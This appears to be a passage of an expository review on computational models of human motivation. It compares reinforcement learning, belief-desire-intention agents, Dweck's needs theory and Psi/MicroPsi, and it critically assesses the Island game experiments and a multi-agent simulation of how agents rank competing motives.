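# Where an agent's goals come from and how they are ranked: computational models of human motivation

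## Needs, goals and plans: the two questions

Motivation is what makes people start doing something and guides what they do from then on. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly by naming a few needs and describing in words how they shape behaviour. Since the 1960s, a smaller group of researchers in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence has tried to build computer models of it. Some want to explain human behaviour, and others want to build machines that can decide for themselves what to do.

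A woman has a free afternoon. She hasn't seen a friend all week, she has been stuck on the same piano piece for a month, and her landlord has sent a letter hinting at a change to the lease. She could do something about any of these, and by two o'clock she is calling a friend to arrange dinner.

Her demand for company is a need, which she can satisfy for a while but never permanently. It has a set point, a target level beyond which more company brings no benefit. A week alone has left her well below that level. Her loneliness is an urge (some authors say "drive"), a signal that a need is unmet, and it grows as she falls further below the set point. Dinner tonight is a goal, a state or event that she tries to bring about. Unlike the need, it will be over by ten. Phoning, choosing a restaurant and catching the bus make up her plan. A need paired with a plan for satisfying it is a motive. This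 sense of the term comes from *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), a paper on simulated agents. Each motive in the paper also has a number, its motive strength, and the agent acts on the motive with the highest strength.

Needs and goals are easy to confuse because ordinary speech uses "want" for both. "I want company" expresses a need, while "I want to have dinner with Ana" expresses a goal. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, illustrate the difference with greed. Greed can't be a goal because it doesn't describe a state of the world that anyone could bring about, but it can give someone a reason to form the goal of robbing a bank.

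Any account of an agent with self-chosen goals, meaning goals it picks or invents without a user or designer setting them, has to explain where those goals come from and how they are ranked. In this example, it has to explain why a need for company led to the goal of dinner at a restaurant, when it could have led to a choir rehearsal or an hour on a dating app, and why dinner ranked ahead of the piano and the letter.

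The second question is harder than it looks, because people seem to rank goals differently before and after they commit to one. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly cites procrastination as evidence. People put off a tax return for weeks, then start it and find that it wasn't so bad. He argues that people are cautious about choosing a goal because, once they start pursuing it, they develop tunnel vision and will neglect other needs to finish. If he is right, a model with a single fixed ranking will be wrong about people's priorities either before or after they commit.

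### Designs that start with the goal in place

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to build agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the reward it expects to collect over time. The reward is set outside the agent. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the user supplies it.

Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that this setup leaves nothing out. His reward hypothesis is that whatever we mean by goals and purposes, we can treat it as maximising the expected total of a single incoming number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true for that to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and prove that a reward function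 can reproduce those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard ones from utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both options doesn't flip the preference.
- Continuity: if A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

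The fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Put the same experience $t$ in front of two different histories, and the difference in value between them must scale by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on $t$. Together the axioms give

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The value of an experience followed by a history $h$ is the reward for that experience plus the discounted value of $h$.

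These conditions are somewhat restrictive for creatures with needs. Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or rank them equally, but someone may have no view on how an evening with her father compares with mastering a piano piece. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection, arguing that a reward function can only encode goals that are comparable and share a common measure. The fifth axiom is restrictive too. A second lunch is worth less than the first, but a reward computed from the latest experience alone will be the same for both unless that experience includes a signal of how full the agent is.

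Even where all five axioms hold, the theorem assumes that preferences already exist. Bowling and colleagues consider both the agent's preferences and its designer's, but don't explain where either come from. Reinforcement learning does rank courses of action by expected reward, but the ranking depends on the reward the designer chose. Appealing to biology doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) acknowledges, it isn't obvious on what basis the human body generates its own reward signal.

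Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, held that people have several independent motivators and that no single master goal yields all the others. This is a reason to doubt that one quantity underlies all motivation, but it doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, since a weighted sum of several needs is still one number. The explanation would then depend on the needs and their weights, and the hypothesis specifies neither.

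The other classic design, the belief-desire-intention framework, builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planning agents (reviewed in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, 2025). Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it is pursuing. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, applied the framework to an air traffic system under test at Sydney airport. The system might have to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximise runway throughput, and it might be unable to do all three.

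Rao and Georgeff care most about when an agent should reconsider. Recomputing the best action at every step takes too long, but never recomputing means following a plan even after conditions have changed. Their agents store the current choice as an intention, and a commitment rule determines when to drop it. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change in belief or desire that conflicts with its intention, while an "open-minded" agent lets changes in either overturn it. This is a serious contribution to the question of priority, and it anticipates O'Reilly's point about how agents persist with a goal they are already pursuing. However, the desires are objectives that someone has asked the system to accomplish, and their priorities or payoffs are inputs that the agent does not directly control.

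Agents in this tradition can acquire new goals. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) describes the usual principle that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will serve others it already has. This principle leaves the agent's first goals unexplained, because there are no earlier goals for them to serve.

Luck and d'Inverno tried to break the regress by putting motivations beneath goals. Their autonomous agent has a set of motivations, such as hunger or curiosity, each with a strength. It also has a store of known goals and a function that scores each set of goals by how well it would serve the agent's current motivations. The agent adds the set with the highest score. This gives a clear outline of how to set priorities, although the framework doesn't specify how to calculate the scores. It only partly explains where goals come from, because the agent retrieves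 them from the store and the paper doesn't explain how they got there.

Nearly three decades later, *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026), which sets out a framework for artificial characters with lasting personalities, still leaves to future work both how internal conditions give rise to goals and how some goals gain priority over others. It proposes a sensible test, which is to leave the agent without instructions and see whether it comes up with goals that make sense in context and then sticks to them.

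### Which needs?

If goals come from needs, someone has to say what the needs are. Psychologists have not agreed on a list.

| Theory | Needs | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | No order; people require all three |
| Dweck's theory | Acceptance, predictability, competence; later trust, control, self-esteem or status; self-coherence | No fixed order; temperament can strengthen one |
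| McClelland | Achievement, affiliation, power | Varies with the person |
| Maslow | Physiological needs, safety, belonging, esteem, self-actualisation | Lower levels first, for everyone |
| Reiss | Sixteen, including eating and vengeance | Varies with the person |

The lists differ partly because theorists used different criteria for what counts as a need. Early theorists such as William McDougall and Henry Murray named needs freely, and their lists grew long. Self-determination theory is stricter. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, define needs as conditions that people must meet for psychological growth, integrity and well-being, and Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) stress that a candidate must meet set criteria to count as a need. A strong desire for something does not by itself qualify it. Three needs have met the criteria: autonomy, the sense that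 one's actions are one's own choice; competence, the sense of being effective and growing more able; and relatedness, the sense of connection and belonging. In this theory, the three sustain intrinsic motivation, the pursuit of an activity for its own sake.

David McClelland instead used achievement, affiliation (the need to belong and be accepted) and power to explain why people in the same situation pursue different things. Power would probably fail Deci and Ryan's test, since plenty of people flourish without much of it, but it may be indispensable for explaining what a particular politician does. Steven Reiss's profile of sixteen needs has the same purpose, which is why it includes vengeance.

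Abraham Maslow's hierarchy is the best known of these theories and the only one in the table that ranks needs in the same order for everyone. It holds that people attend to food and sleep first, then to safety, and so on up to self-actualisation, the fulfilment of one's potential. *MotiveBench* (2025), a test of how well language models reason about human motives, still uses his five levels, alongside Reiss's sixteen needs. *MultivationBench* (2026), a similar test built on picture stories, uses an eight-level version and treats Maslow's theory as an account of which needs come first and Reiss's as an account of how people differ.

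A strict order of needs doesn't hold up well as a rule of priority. O'Reilly points to suicide, and to voters who disregard their own economic and health interests out of group loyalty. He also notes that soldiers and parents report high satisfaction with their lives despite more hardship from moment to moment. These cases suggest that a lower need such as hunger takes priority when it is pressing enough, so priority is a matter of degree, which a strict order can't represent.

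### Dweck's chain from needs to goals

In *From needs to goals and representations* (2017), Carol Dweck, the psychologist known for her work on "mindsets", proposed the theory that bears most directly on where goals come from. She begins with three needs that are present at birth or soon after and don't derive from any others. The first is acceptance, the infant's form of affiliation. The second is competence, which Deci and Ryan's theory also includes. The third is optimal predictability, a need for certainty about what follows what and what causes what. She calls it "optimal" because too much predictability is also unwelcome.

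Pairs of these needs combine into compound needs: predictability and acceptance into trust, competence and predictability into control, and acceptance and competence into self-esteem or status. Self-coherence, the need to feel psychologically intact, sits above them and has two parts, identity (who am I?) and meaning (how does my world fit together?). *Carol Dweck's new theory on the foundations of personality* (2017), on the blog Progress Focused, describes self-coherence as a third layer, whereas Wierts, Zumbo and colleagues count it as a fourth compound need in *An Examination of Dweck's Psychological Needs Model in Relation to Exercise-Related Well-Being* (2021). More importantly, Dweck departs from Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory by reducing autonomy to one facet of control and adding predictability to the basic needs.

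A need prompts a goal. The person pursues the goal and stores the experience as beliefs, emotions and action tendencies, which Dweck abbreviates to BEATs. These stored representations shape the next goal. A summary by the American Psychological Association, Medical Xpress' *Personality* (2018), illustrates this with two people who both need competence. One believes that ability is fixed, so a hard task could expose a permanent lack of ability, and she may choose an easier one. The other believes that ability grows with effort, so he takes the hard task and keeps at it after setbacks. The same need leads them to opposite goals, and over the years an observer would call the second person conscientious.

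This helps answer where goals come from, because it explains why a need alone never determines a goal. It explains less about how goals are ranked. A shy or fearful child may have a stronger need for predictability, but the theory has no rule for weighing that need against the others.

Wierts and colleagues tested whether predictability is a need separate from competence, autonomy and relatedness. They gave 559 adults questionnaires about exercise and used factor analysis, a method for finding which items cluster together. A model that treated predictability as separate fitted much better than one that merged it with the other three needs (an error of 0.029 against 0.099, where lower is better). Among the 403 people who answered again four weeks later, how they had expected exercise to feel was the most consistent predictor of how they felt while doing it.

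I'd be cautious about reading that as support for a need. The scale ran from unpleasant to pleasant, so a high score meant someone expected to enjoy exercise. A person who was certain she would hate it would have scored at the bottom.

### What a model has to state

Dweck's theory is verbal and leaves much open, including how strongly a half-met need motivates an agent and how much one failure changes a belief. Someone has to decide these things before a program based on the theory can run.

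*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), a design for chat agents, computes the urge for each need $i$ as

$$u_i = \omega_i\,\phi_i(t_i - n_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the target level, $n_i$ the present level, $\omega_i$ the importance of the need, and $\phi_i$ a curve that turns the gap between the two levels into pressure. The paper recommends a curve, such as an S-shape, on which small gaps produce little pressure and the pressure rises quickly as the gap grows.

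That choice can change what she does that afternoon, even though unmet needs press harder either way. Suppose that levels run from 0 to 1 and both targets are 1. Company stands at 0.7 and competence at 0.2, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0.8, and company matters three times as much to her. If pressure equals the gap, the weighted pressures are 0.9 for company and 0.8 for competence, so she phones her friend. An S-curve centred on 0.5 (a logistic function of steepness 10) turns the same gaps into pressures of about 0.12 and 0.95. After weighting, company has 0.36 and competence 0.95, so she sits down at the piano.

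Writing the rule down also exposes a slip in the paper's text, which calls $n_i$ a need deficit. The formula subtracts $n_i$ from a target, so if $n_i$ were a deficit, the urge would weaken as the deficit grew. The formula only works if $n_i$ is the present level.

A formal model can even cast doubt on the needs themselves. "She practises because she needs competence" doesn't explain how the need produces the practising. A program rewarded only for finding new information will keep exploring and improving as if it needed competence, even though it has no variable for competence. Some psychologists conclude that high-level needs are labels for patterns of behaviour, but Scarantino (2025) argues in *Motivational constructs* that they are real causes.

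Model-builders have taken both approaches. The architecture in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* starts from a predefined set of demands, each with its own urge signal. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) instead searches existing reinforcement-learning formulas for ones that match what self-determination theory means by competence. Experiments are still needed to find out which of them, if any, describes people.

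## Psi theory: goals as learned ways to satisfy needs

In Psi theory, an agent has a fixed set of needs, and a goal is a situation it has learned to associate with one of them. Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, developed the theory and helped turn part of it into a working program. Joscha Bach has extended it since 2003 as MicroPsi, an architecture for artificial agents. In *Modeling Motivation in MicroPsi 2*, Bach (2015) explains that the agent starts with no goals and acquires them by learning from experience what satisfies its needs. It can drop or change its goals by thinking, but not its needs.

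The alternative is to name a motive for each thing people pursue. Detje, in *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI*, objects that the list of motives then grows as long as the list of pursuits, and he cites a 1924 survey that found 14,046 supposed instincts in the literature. Similarly, he objects that in ACT and Soar, two well-known computer models of human thinking, a programmer writes in the goal, usually "solve the task".

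### From a draining tank to a goal

Dörner compares each need to a tank that drains over time and has a set point. *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities* (Elkady, 2006), a dissertation that Dörner supervised, describes the need for water in a simulated robot with a steam engine. A sensor compares the boiler's water level with the set point. If the level is low, the robot tops up the boiler from a reserve tank. If that doesn't close the gap, an urge arises and the robot has to look for water. Similarly, a cold person shivers without deciding to, and has to look for a jumper if shivering isn't enough.

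Suppose the robot comes across a pool and drinks. The rising water level in its boiler produces a pleasure signal, which triggers learning. The robot stores the pool as a goal for thirst and the actions that led there as a routine. When the level falls further below its target, a pain signal marks the current situation as one to avoid. Pleasure comes from the change in level, so a robot with a full boiler gets none from drinking.

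The learning also covers the steps that came earlier. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, a set of lecture slides (Bach, 2016), describes an agent that keeps a running record of situations. A pleasure signal strengthens the links between the present situation and those recorded before it, so the agent can later use the chain of steps that ended at the pool as a plan.

In Psi theory, the need for company led the woman with a free afternoon to dinner because dinners with friends have filled that tank before. When the tank runs low, the urge activates her memories of Ana, the restaurant and the phone call. If she has never had a good evening at a choir, the urge has no link to choirs. Someone with the same need and a different past would form a different goal. Dweck's theory has the same consequence, but it attributes the influence of the past to beliefs rather than reinforcement.

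Three of the tanks have nothing to do with the body:

- Affiliation fills with smiles, praise and other signs of acceptance, and drains with frowns and reproach. Praise from someone the agent respects counts for more.
- Certainty fills when predictions come true and drains when something unexpected happens. Bach also calls this need exploration or uncertainty reduction.
- Competence fills with success and drains with failure. Satisfying any other need counts as a success, so a long spell of thirst also lowers competence.

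In Bach's account, an agent goes through a sequence of checks before a new urge takes over its behaviour. If something that would satisfy the urge is nearby, the agent takes it and carries on with what it was doing. Otherwise, it subtracts a selection threshold from the new urge's strength, and interrupts its current activity only if the result is still stronger than the urge it is already serving. It then searches memory for a known route to a goal. If it finds none, it tries to build a plan from actions it knows. If that fails too, it gives up on the urge for the moment, and its need for certainty grows, which makes it more likely to explore. When several motives have workable plans, the agent picks one by weighing expected reward, urgency and chance of success against the resources the plan would use.

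Once the agent has committed to a motive, the selection threshold changes the ranking, so a rival motive that would have won before can now lose. This effect resembles the tunnel vision O'Reilly describes and Rao and Georgeff's commitment rules, but in Psi theory it comes from one adjustable number, which rises with the strength and urgency of the current motive.

### The formulas for urge and urgency

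Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger, in *Extending MicroPsi's Model of Motivation and Emotion for Conversational Agents* (2019), turn the tank into formulas. Each need has a value $v$ between 0 (empty) and 1 (full), and a weight $\omega$ for how much it matters compared with other needs. The strength of the urge at time $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \omega\,(1 - v_{t-1})^2$$

This is the urge formula from *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, with the target set to 1 and the curve set to the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the urge.

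Urgency has its own formula:

$$\beta_t = \omega\left(\frac{k - \text{remaining time}_t}{k}\right)^2$$

Here $k$ sets how far ahead a deadline starts to add urgency, and both bracketed terms stay between 0 and 1. Suppose $k$ is ten days, the weight is 1, and the woman has to answer her landlord. With eight days left, the urgency is 0.04, and with one day left it is 0.81. Bach and colleagues keep urge and urgency separate because there can be little time to satisfy even a weak need.

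Bach's 2015 version didn't separate urge from urgency as well. It defined the urge as the distance from the target, and urgency as that distance divided by the whole range between the target and the point where the system stops working. If the target is 1 and that point is 0, the urge and the urgency are always equal, a problem that adding time fixed.

Three more parameters control how the level changes. Decay is how fast it falls on its own, gain is how strongly a good event raises it, and loss is how strongly a bad event lowers it. Suppose the woman's affiliation level is 0.9 on Monday and decays by 0.1 a day, so it is 0.5 by Friday. A colleague then snubs her. If the snub has a size of 0.2 and her loss is 0.5, the level drops by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, to 0.4. With a weight of 1, her urge for company is $(1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.36$. Dinner has a size of 0.5 and her gain is 0.8, so it raises the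 level by 0.4, to 0.8, and the urge falls to 0.04.

Changing one parameter at a time shows what each does:

- With half the decay, she is at 0.6 after the snub and her urge is only 0.16.
- With a loss of 1, the snub takes her down to 0.3 and the urge rises to 0.49.
- With half the gain, dinner lifts her only to 0.6, so she will want company again sooner.
- With a weight of 2, the urge before dinner doubles to 0.72, although the tank is no emptier.

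The steady decay is a simplification. Bach and colleagues suggest an S-shaped curve on which a tank drains slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

### How expectations feed certainty and competence

People can enjoy a dinner before it happens and suffer over a quarrel that never comes. Bach and colleagues model this by letting an expected event change a need in advance. The anticipated effects of good and bad events are

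$$\hat{\delta}^{+} = c\,s\,\frac{r}{1 + d\,\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \hat{\delta}^{-} = c\,(1 - s)\,\frac{r}{1 + d\,\varepsilon}$$

where $r$ is the reward (negative for a bad event), $c$ is how sure the agent is that the event will happen, $s$ is its skill at securing the benefit or avoiding the harm, $\varepsilon$ is the time left, and $d$ is how steeply it discounts the future.

If dinner is worth 0.4, is one day away and is 90% certain, and her skill is 0.8 and the discount rate is 0.5, looking forward to it gives her 0.192. A quarrel of the same size, equally likely and equally near, takes away only 0.048, because she is good at handling quarrels. With a skill of 0.2, the two numbers would swap. These effects arise only while the agent is attending to the event, so an agent that keeps returning to a threat it can't handle keeps incurring the loss.

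An agent's certainty rises when an expected event happens and falls when it doesn't. If the event was also one of the agent's goals, competence rises or falls too. The two needs can also move in opposite directions. A cook who gets a good result by accident gains competence because she affected the world, but loses certainty because she couldn't predict the result. *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* counts a fulfilled expectation as a gain in certainty even when the expected event was unpleasant, so someone who expects a rejection and gets it loses affiliation but gains certainty.

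In Psi theory, the tanks for certainty and competence give rise to goals that serve no bodily need. An agent low on certainty has a reason to investigate something it doesn't understand. An agent low on competence has a reason to look for a task it can master, and Bach suggests that this contributes to procrastination, since a person who expects to fail at her tax return can restore her competence faster by tidying her desk. This explanation and O'Reilly's make different predictions. If Bach is right, an easy success beforehand should make the tax return less daunting.

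### How needs change the way an agent thinks

In Psi theory, the state of the needs adjusts a handful of settings, called modulators, that affect perception, memory and planning. An emotion is a pattern in those settings, so the theory has no separate module for emotion.

Arousal is general readiness to act, and it rises with the combined strength and urgency of all the needs. Resolution level is the amount of detail used in perceiving, remembering and planning. Focus is the selection threshold described above, and when it is high, other tasks are less likely to replace the current one. Focus rises when the current goal is strong and urgent, and falls when the agent's general competence is low. MicroPsi has three other modulators, for how pleasant the situation is, how much the agent feels in control of it, and how often the agent checks its surroundings.

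Dörner and Starker's *Should successful agents have Emotions?* (2004) uses anger as an example. When an agent's competence suddenly drops, its arousal rises and its resolution falls, so it recalls only some of its options, plans roughly, acts quickly and takes risks. This can be useful when there is no time to think.

The two versions of the theory don't quite agree on how these settings change together. In Dörner and Starker's example, arousal rises while resolution falls, but in Bach's 2015 account, high arousal raises the resolution level and urgency lowers it. The 2019 formula for arousal also contains a mistake, or at least an unexplained choice. It multiplies each urge by the weight of its need, which the urge already includes, so doubling a need's weight roughly quadruples its contribution to arousal.

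### Personality as a set of parameters

If two agents have the same needs but different weights, gains, losses and decay rates, they will behave differently. Bach proposes that much of human personality comes down to such differences. He illustrates this with the "Big Five", the standard description of personality along five dimensions. Extraversion, for example, comes from an affiliation tank that drains quickly, which forces the agent to keep seeking company. The settings for the other four have changed between papers:

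| Trait | *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* | Bach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | High decay and gain for competence and certainty | High weight and gain for competence, certainty and aesthetics |
| Conscientiousness | High loss and low gain for competence and certainty | High weight and loss for competence and certainty |
| Agreeableness | High decay and loss for affiliation, low gain for competence | High weight and loss for affiliation, low weight and gain for competence |
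| Neuroticism | High loss and decay for competence and certainty | High loss for competence, certainty and affiliation |

Most of these changes are small, and the overlap is considerable. But neither column is based on measurements of people. Bach chose settings that would produce behaviour matching the description of each trait, and some of them nearly restate that description. A high loss for competence, for example, means reacting strongly to failure, which is already part of the description of neuroticism. The proposal would be more informative if settings inferred from one kind of behaviour predicted another, such as how long a person persists at a puzzle. The earlier paper describes plans for such comparisons.

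In 2019, Bach and colleagues watched videos of actors, marked by hand each event that would satisfy or frustrate a need, and had the model display the resulting urges and modulators in real time. They acknowledge that this can't show that the model is psychologically accurate. The annotators also did a difficult part of the work themselves when they decided what each event meant to the person in the video.

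### The Island experiments

The main comparisons between Psi and people use a computer game called Island. Detje explains in *„Insel“* that human players and the Psi program both had to be able to play it unaided. Players steer a robot around a set of linked locations and have to keep it running while collecting as many "nuggets" as they can. The robot needs water and fuel, which it can get from things like hazelnuts and sunflower seeds, and it can be damaged. When Psi plays, no person steers the robot, and it acts on its own needs.

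The earliest comparison considered here, Detje's *PSI plays "island"* (1999), compared 29 people with 19 runs of the program. The scores were close. People collected an average of 39.0 of the 80 nuggets and Psi collected 41.8; people visited an average of 31.1 of the 45 locations and Psi visited 29.4. But Psi moved from place to place much more and handled objects much less, while people preferred to examine what was in front of them.

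Dörner and Starker compared 20 people with 20 simulated agents on eight measures over two hours of play. The agents had different "personalities", which were different settings for parameters such as how steeply arousal rises with need. Dörner and Starker report a canonical correlation of .88 between people and agents and conclude that the two agreed well.

Elkady's dissertation appears to describe the same experiment in full. He had 40 players in two groups, one on an island where resources grew back and one where they didn't. He sorted the players by strategy: some put nuggets first, some put survival first, some balanced the two, and some repeated the same actions whether or not they worked. He then chose 20 sets of parameters to imitate the 20 people in the first group. He also ran 20 agents that all shared a single set, which he had designed to imitate the players who put nuggets first.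 The averages were:

| Measure | 20 people | 20 agents, individual settings | 20 agents, one shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 267 | 327 | 317 |
| Failed moves | 351 | 297 | 312 |
| Places visited | 64 | 70 | 72 |
| Breakdowns | 4.5 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Objects approached | 292 | 258 | 246 |
| Objects handled successfully | 319 | 213 | 248 |
| Failed attempts to handle objects | 277 | 241 | 211 |
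| Nuggets | 82 | 81 | 97 |

The match on nuggets is impressive, but the match on the overall profile is much less informative than a correlation of .88 suggests. An ordinary correlation across the eight averages is .93 for the agents with individual settings and .95 for the agents with one shared setting, even though the agents with the shared setting broke down almost three times as often as people did. The correlations are high because everyone who plays this game makes hundreds of moves and has only a few breakdowns, so any agent that plays at all competently will produce roughly the right profile.

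The .88 is also hard to interpret because Dörner and Starker don't say exactly what they put into the canonical correlation. This method weights two sets of measures so that the weighted combinations correlate as strongly as possible. If they used 20 human–agent pairs with eight measures on each side, random numbers would usually score higher than .88, because the weights can be chosen so freely. Dörner and Starker describe the result as highly significant, so they probably did something else.

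### What adjustable parameters do to the evidence

Elkady varied 14 parameters across his 20 individual settings, and he also adjusted how long a simulation ran to reflect how fast people played. This gave him more adjustable numbers than measures to match. Detje's paper on affiliation cites work in which changes to Psi's parameters reproduced very different people "exactly" on the most important measures, and he presents this as a strength. It shows that the architecture is flexible, but a model that can imitate anyone after tuning rules out very little, so its success is weak evidence that people work the same way.

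Two of Elkady's individual cases illustrate the problem. Participant 28 balanced the robot's needs against collecting nuggets and gathered 64. Participant 38 kept repeating actions that didn't work and gathered 23. Elkady's simulations of them gathered 104 and 15, a difference in the same direction, but the parameters he prints for the two are identical. The runs differed in length (1.5 million cycles against 500,000) and in the version of the island. The second table may be a copying error, since the text describes different settings for participant 38. If the table is right, the difference between the simulated scores did not come from personality.

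A stronger test would be to tune the parameters on part of a person's play and predict the rest. Elkady divided these two participants' play into four sessions, so a small version of this test was possible.

The mismatches may be more informative than the matches, because a difference that survives tuning probably reflects something in the architecture. In Elkady's data, people handled objects successfully 319 times and the tuned agents 213 times, while the agents made more successful moves. Detje had found the same pattern with different players. Perhaps the need for certainty makes people look harder at what is nearby but makes Psi agents look for new places.

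### Fixing arousal and resolution

Dörner and Starker also experimented on the program itself. They fixed arousal and resolution at a medium level in the same 20 agents, so that these settings no longer responded to the agents' needs. These agents broke down significantly more often, collected far fewer nuggets, visited more places and handled far fewer objects successfully. Katrin Hille's earlier study of a forerunner of the program also found that the "emotional" version generally did better.

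The effect was very large, with Dörner and Starker reporting a $t$ statistic of 14.6 for nuggets. If these are the agents in Elkady's dissertation, the spread he reports implies that the fixed agents collected only about 10 nuggets each, compared with 81 for the others. By the same reasoning, average breakdowns rose from about 3 to more than 5.

This is better evidence than the matching profiles, because it changes one part of the model and measures what happens. It shows that these agents depended heavily on modulation, but not that modulation is necessary for playing well. Dörner and Starker tried only one fixed level, medium, which may have been a bad level for this island. Elkady's agents with one shared setting give some reason to suspect so. He set their weights to zero for resolution and 0.1 for arousal, and they collected 97 nuggets each. If a low weight means that a modulator barely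 responds to need, agents can do very well with hardly any modulation.

### Does any of this support the list of needs?

Dörner and Güss (2013), in *PSI*, describe five basic needs. The display that Bach and colleagues built in 2019 tracks twelve, including status, nurturing, romantic affection and aesthetics. These needs compete at the same level and weights set their priorities, whereas Maslow's needs have a fixed order. Bach expanded the list to cover more of human behaviour, but the Island experiments could not have tested whether the additions were right.

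Affiliation had almost no role in these experiments. The robot was alone on the island, and in Elkady's individual settings its affiliation tank drained at a hundredth of the rate of hunger. The game itself involved water, fuel and damage, so any sensible list of needs would have included them. Only the needs for certainty and competence, then, might have distinguished Psi theory from its rivals. But Elkady's shared setting gave competence a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for hunger, and those agents matched the shape of people's average profile just as well as agents with competence weights from 0.3 to 1. The profile is therefore too coarse to show whether an agent has a working need for competence. A better test would be to remove a need from the program, retune everything else, and see whether its predictions of new behaviour got worse.

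Frank Ritter, who edited the series that included Bach's 2009 book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, described the book's models as theoretical explorations rather than validated models of cognition. That description still seems fair, given the evidence.

In the Island program, human players collected nuggets because an experimenter asked them to, and in Detje's study because he paid them by the nugget. Psi has no need that nuggets would satisfy, so the programmer hand-coded an extra motive for collecting them into Elkady's agents, with its own weight alongside hunger and thirst. Elkady suggests that in people this goal rested on achievement motivation and on a feeling of responsibility towards work that he attributes to German culture. Neither is a need in Psi theory. It might be possible to derive the goal from existing needs such as competence or affiliation, for example if an experimenter's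 approval filled the affiliation tank.

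## Ranking competing needs: a simulated society and two other formulas

Dörner's robot was alone on the island, so its need for affiliation had almost no effect. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, by Gianluca Volkmer and Nabil Alsabah, describes a simulation that puts Psi agents in teams of ten on a map of hexagonal tiles, where they look for food, explore, trade information, heal one another and fight. Each agent has five needs: pain avoidance, energy, affiliation, certainty and competence. Several are usually unmet at once, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between them.

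### How the agents rank their motives

An agent scores each motive's plan in four steps:

1. It measures how far each need has fallen below its set point and multiplies the gap by a weight. The weight is 3 for pain avoidance, 2 for energy and 1 for each of the others. A need at or above its set point counts as zero.
2. It multiplies each weighted gap by the satisfaction it expects the plan to bring for that need, and adds up the results.
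3. It adds the plan's urgency, which jumps when, for example, an exploring agent stumbles on food.
4. It multiplies the total by a competence factor, the average of the level in its competence tank and the plan's estimated chance of success.

In symbols, the strength of plan $a$ is

$$m_a = \Big(\sum_i \omega_i \max(0,\, t_i - n_i)\, E_{a,i} + U_a\Big)\cdot\frac{n_c + p_a}{2}$$

Here $t_i$ and $n_i$ are the target and present levels of need $i$, $\omega_i$ is its weight, $E_{a,i}$ is the expected satisfaction, $U_a$ is the urgency, $n_c$ is the level in the competence tank and $p_a$ is the chance of success.

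The agent acts on its strongest motive, but switches to a new one only if it is stronger than the current one by more than 0.02. Without this margin, an agent that was about equally hungry and lonely would keep switching between eating and talking to a friend, because each bite or word would leave the other motive slightly stronger.

Suppose an agent is talking to a friend while it gets hungry. Its weighted gaps are 0.4 for energy and 0.5 for affiliation. It expects a satisfaction of 0.6 from food and 0.4 from talk, nothing is urgent, and both plans succeed 90% of the time. Before the competence factor, food scores $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ and talk scores $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. Affiliation has the larger gap, but food scores higher because the agent expects more satisfaction from it.

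With the competence tank at 0.5, the factor is $(0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7$. Food scores 0.168 and talk scores 0.14. Food's lead of 0.028 is more than the margin, so the agent goes to eat. With the tank at 0.1, the factor is 0.5 and the scores are 0.12 and 0.10. The lead is exactly 0.02, which isn't more than the margin, so the agent keeps talking.

In this example, an agent with little confidence sticks with what it is doing. In Bach's 2015 account of Psi theory, low competence instead lowers the selection threshold, which makes an agent easier to distract. Experiments on people switching between two goals, discussed later, are relevant to how such a threshold should work.

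The example also assumes that each plan satisfies only one need. In the simulation, eating from a known food source adds 0.25 to competence and exchanging information adds 0.05. With those gains included and a set point of 1 for competence, eating scores about 0.10 higher than talking when the competence tank is at 0.5 and 0.11 higher when it is at 0.1, so the agent goes to eat in both cases. Low competence weakens every motive but also strengthens the plans that restore competence.

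The competence factor matters more when plans differ in risk. If a safe plan works 90% of the time and a risky one 30%, their factors are 0.95 and 0.65 for an agent with a full competence tank. The risky plan then needs a reward about one and a half times as large to rank equally. With an empty tank, the factors are 0.45 and 0.15, and the reward must be three times as large. This simple calculation plausibly explains how a run of failures makes someone cautious.

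### The price list

Volkmer and Alsabah wrote the plans by hand, along with how much each one satisfies each need. Some of the payoffs for success are:

| Plan | Affiliation | Certainty | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack another agent | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Explore | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Give food | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
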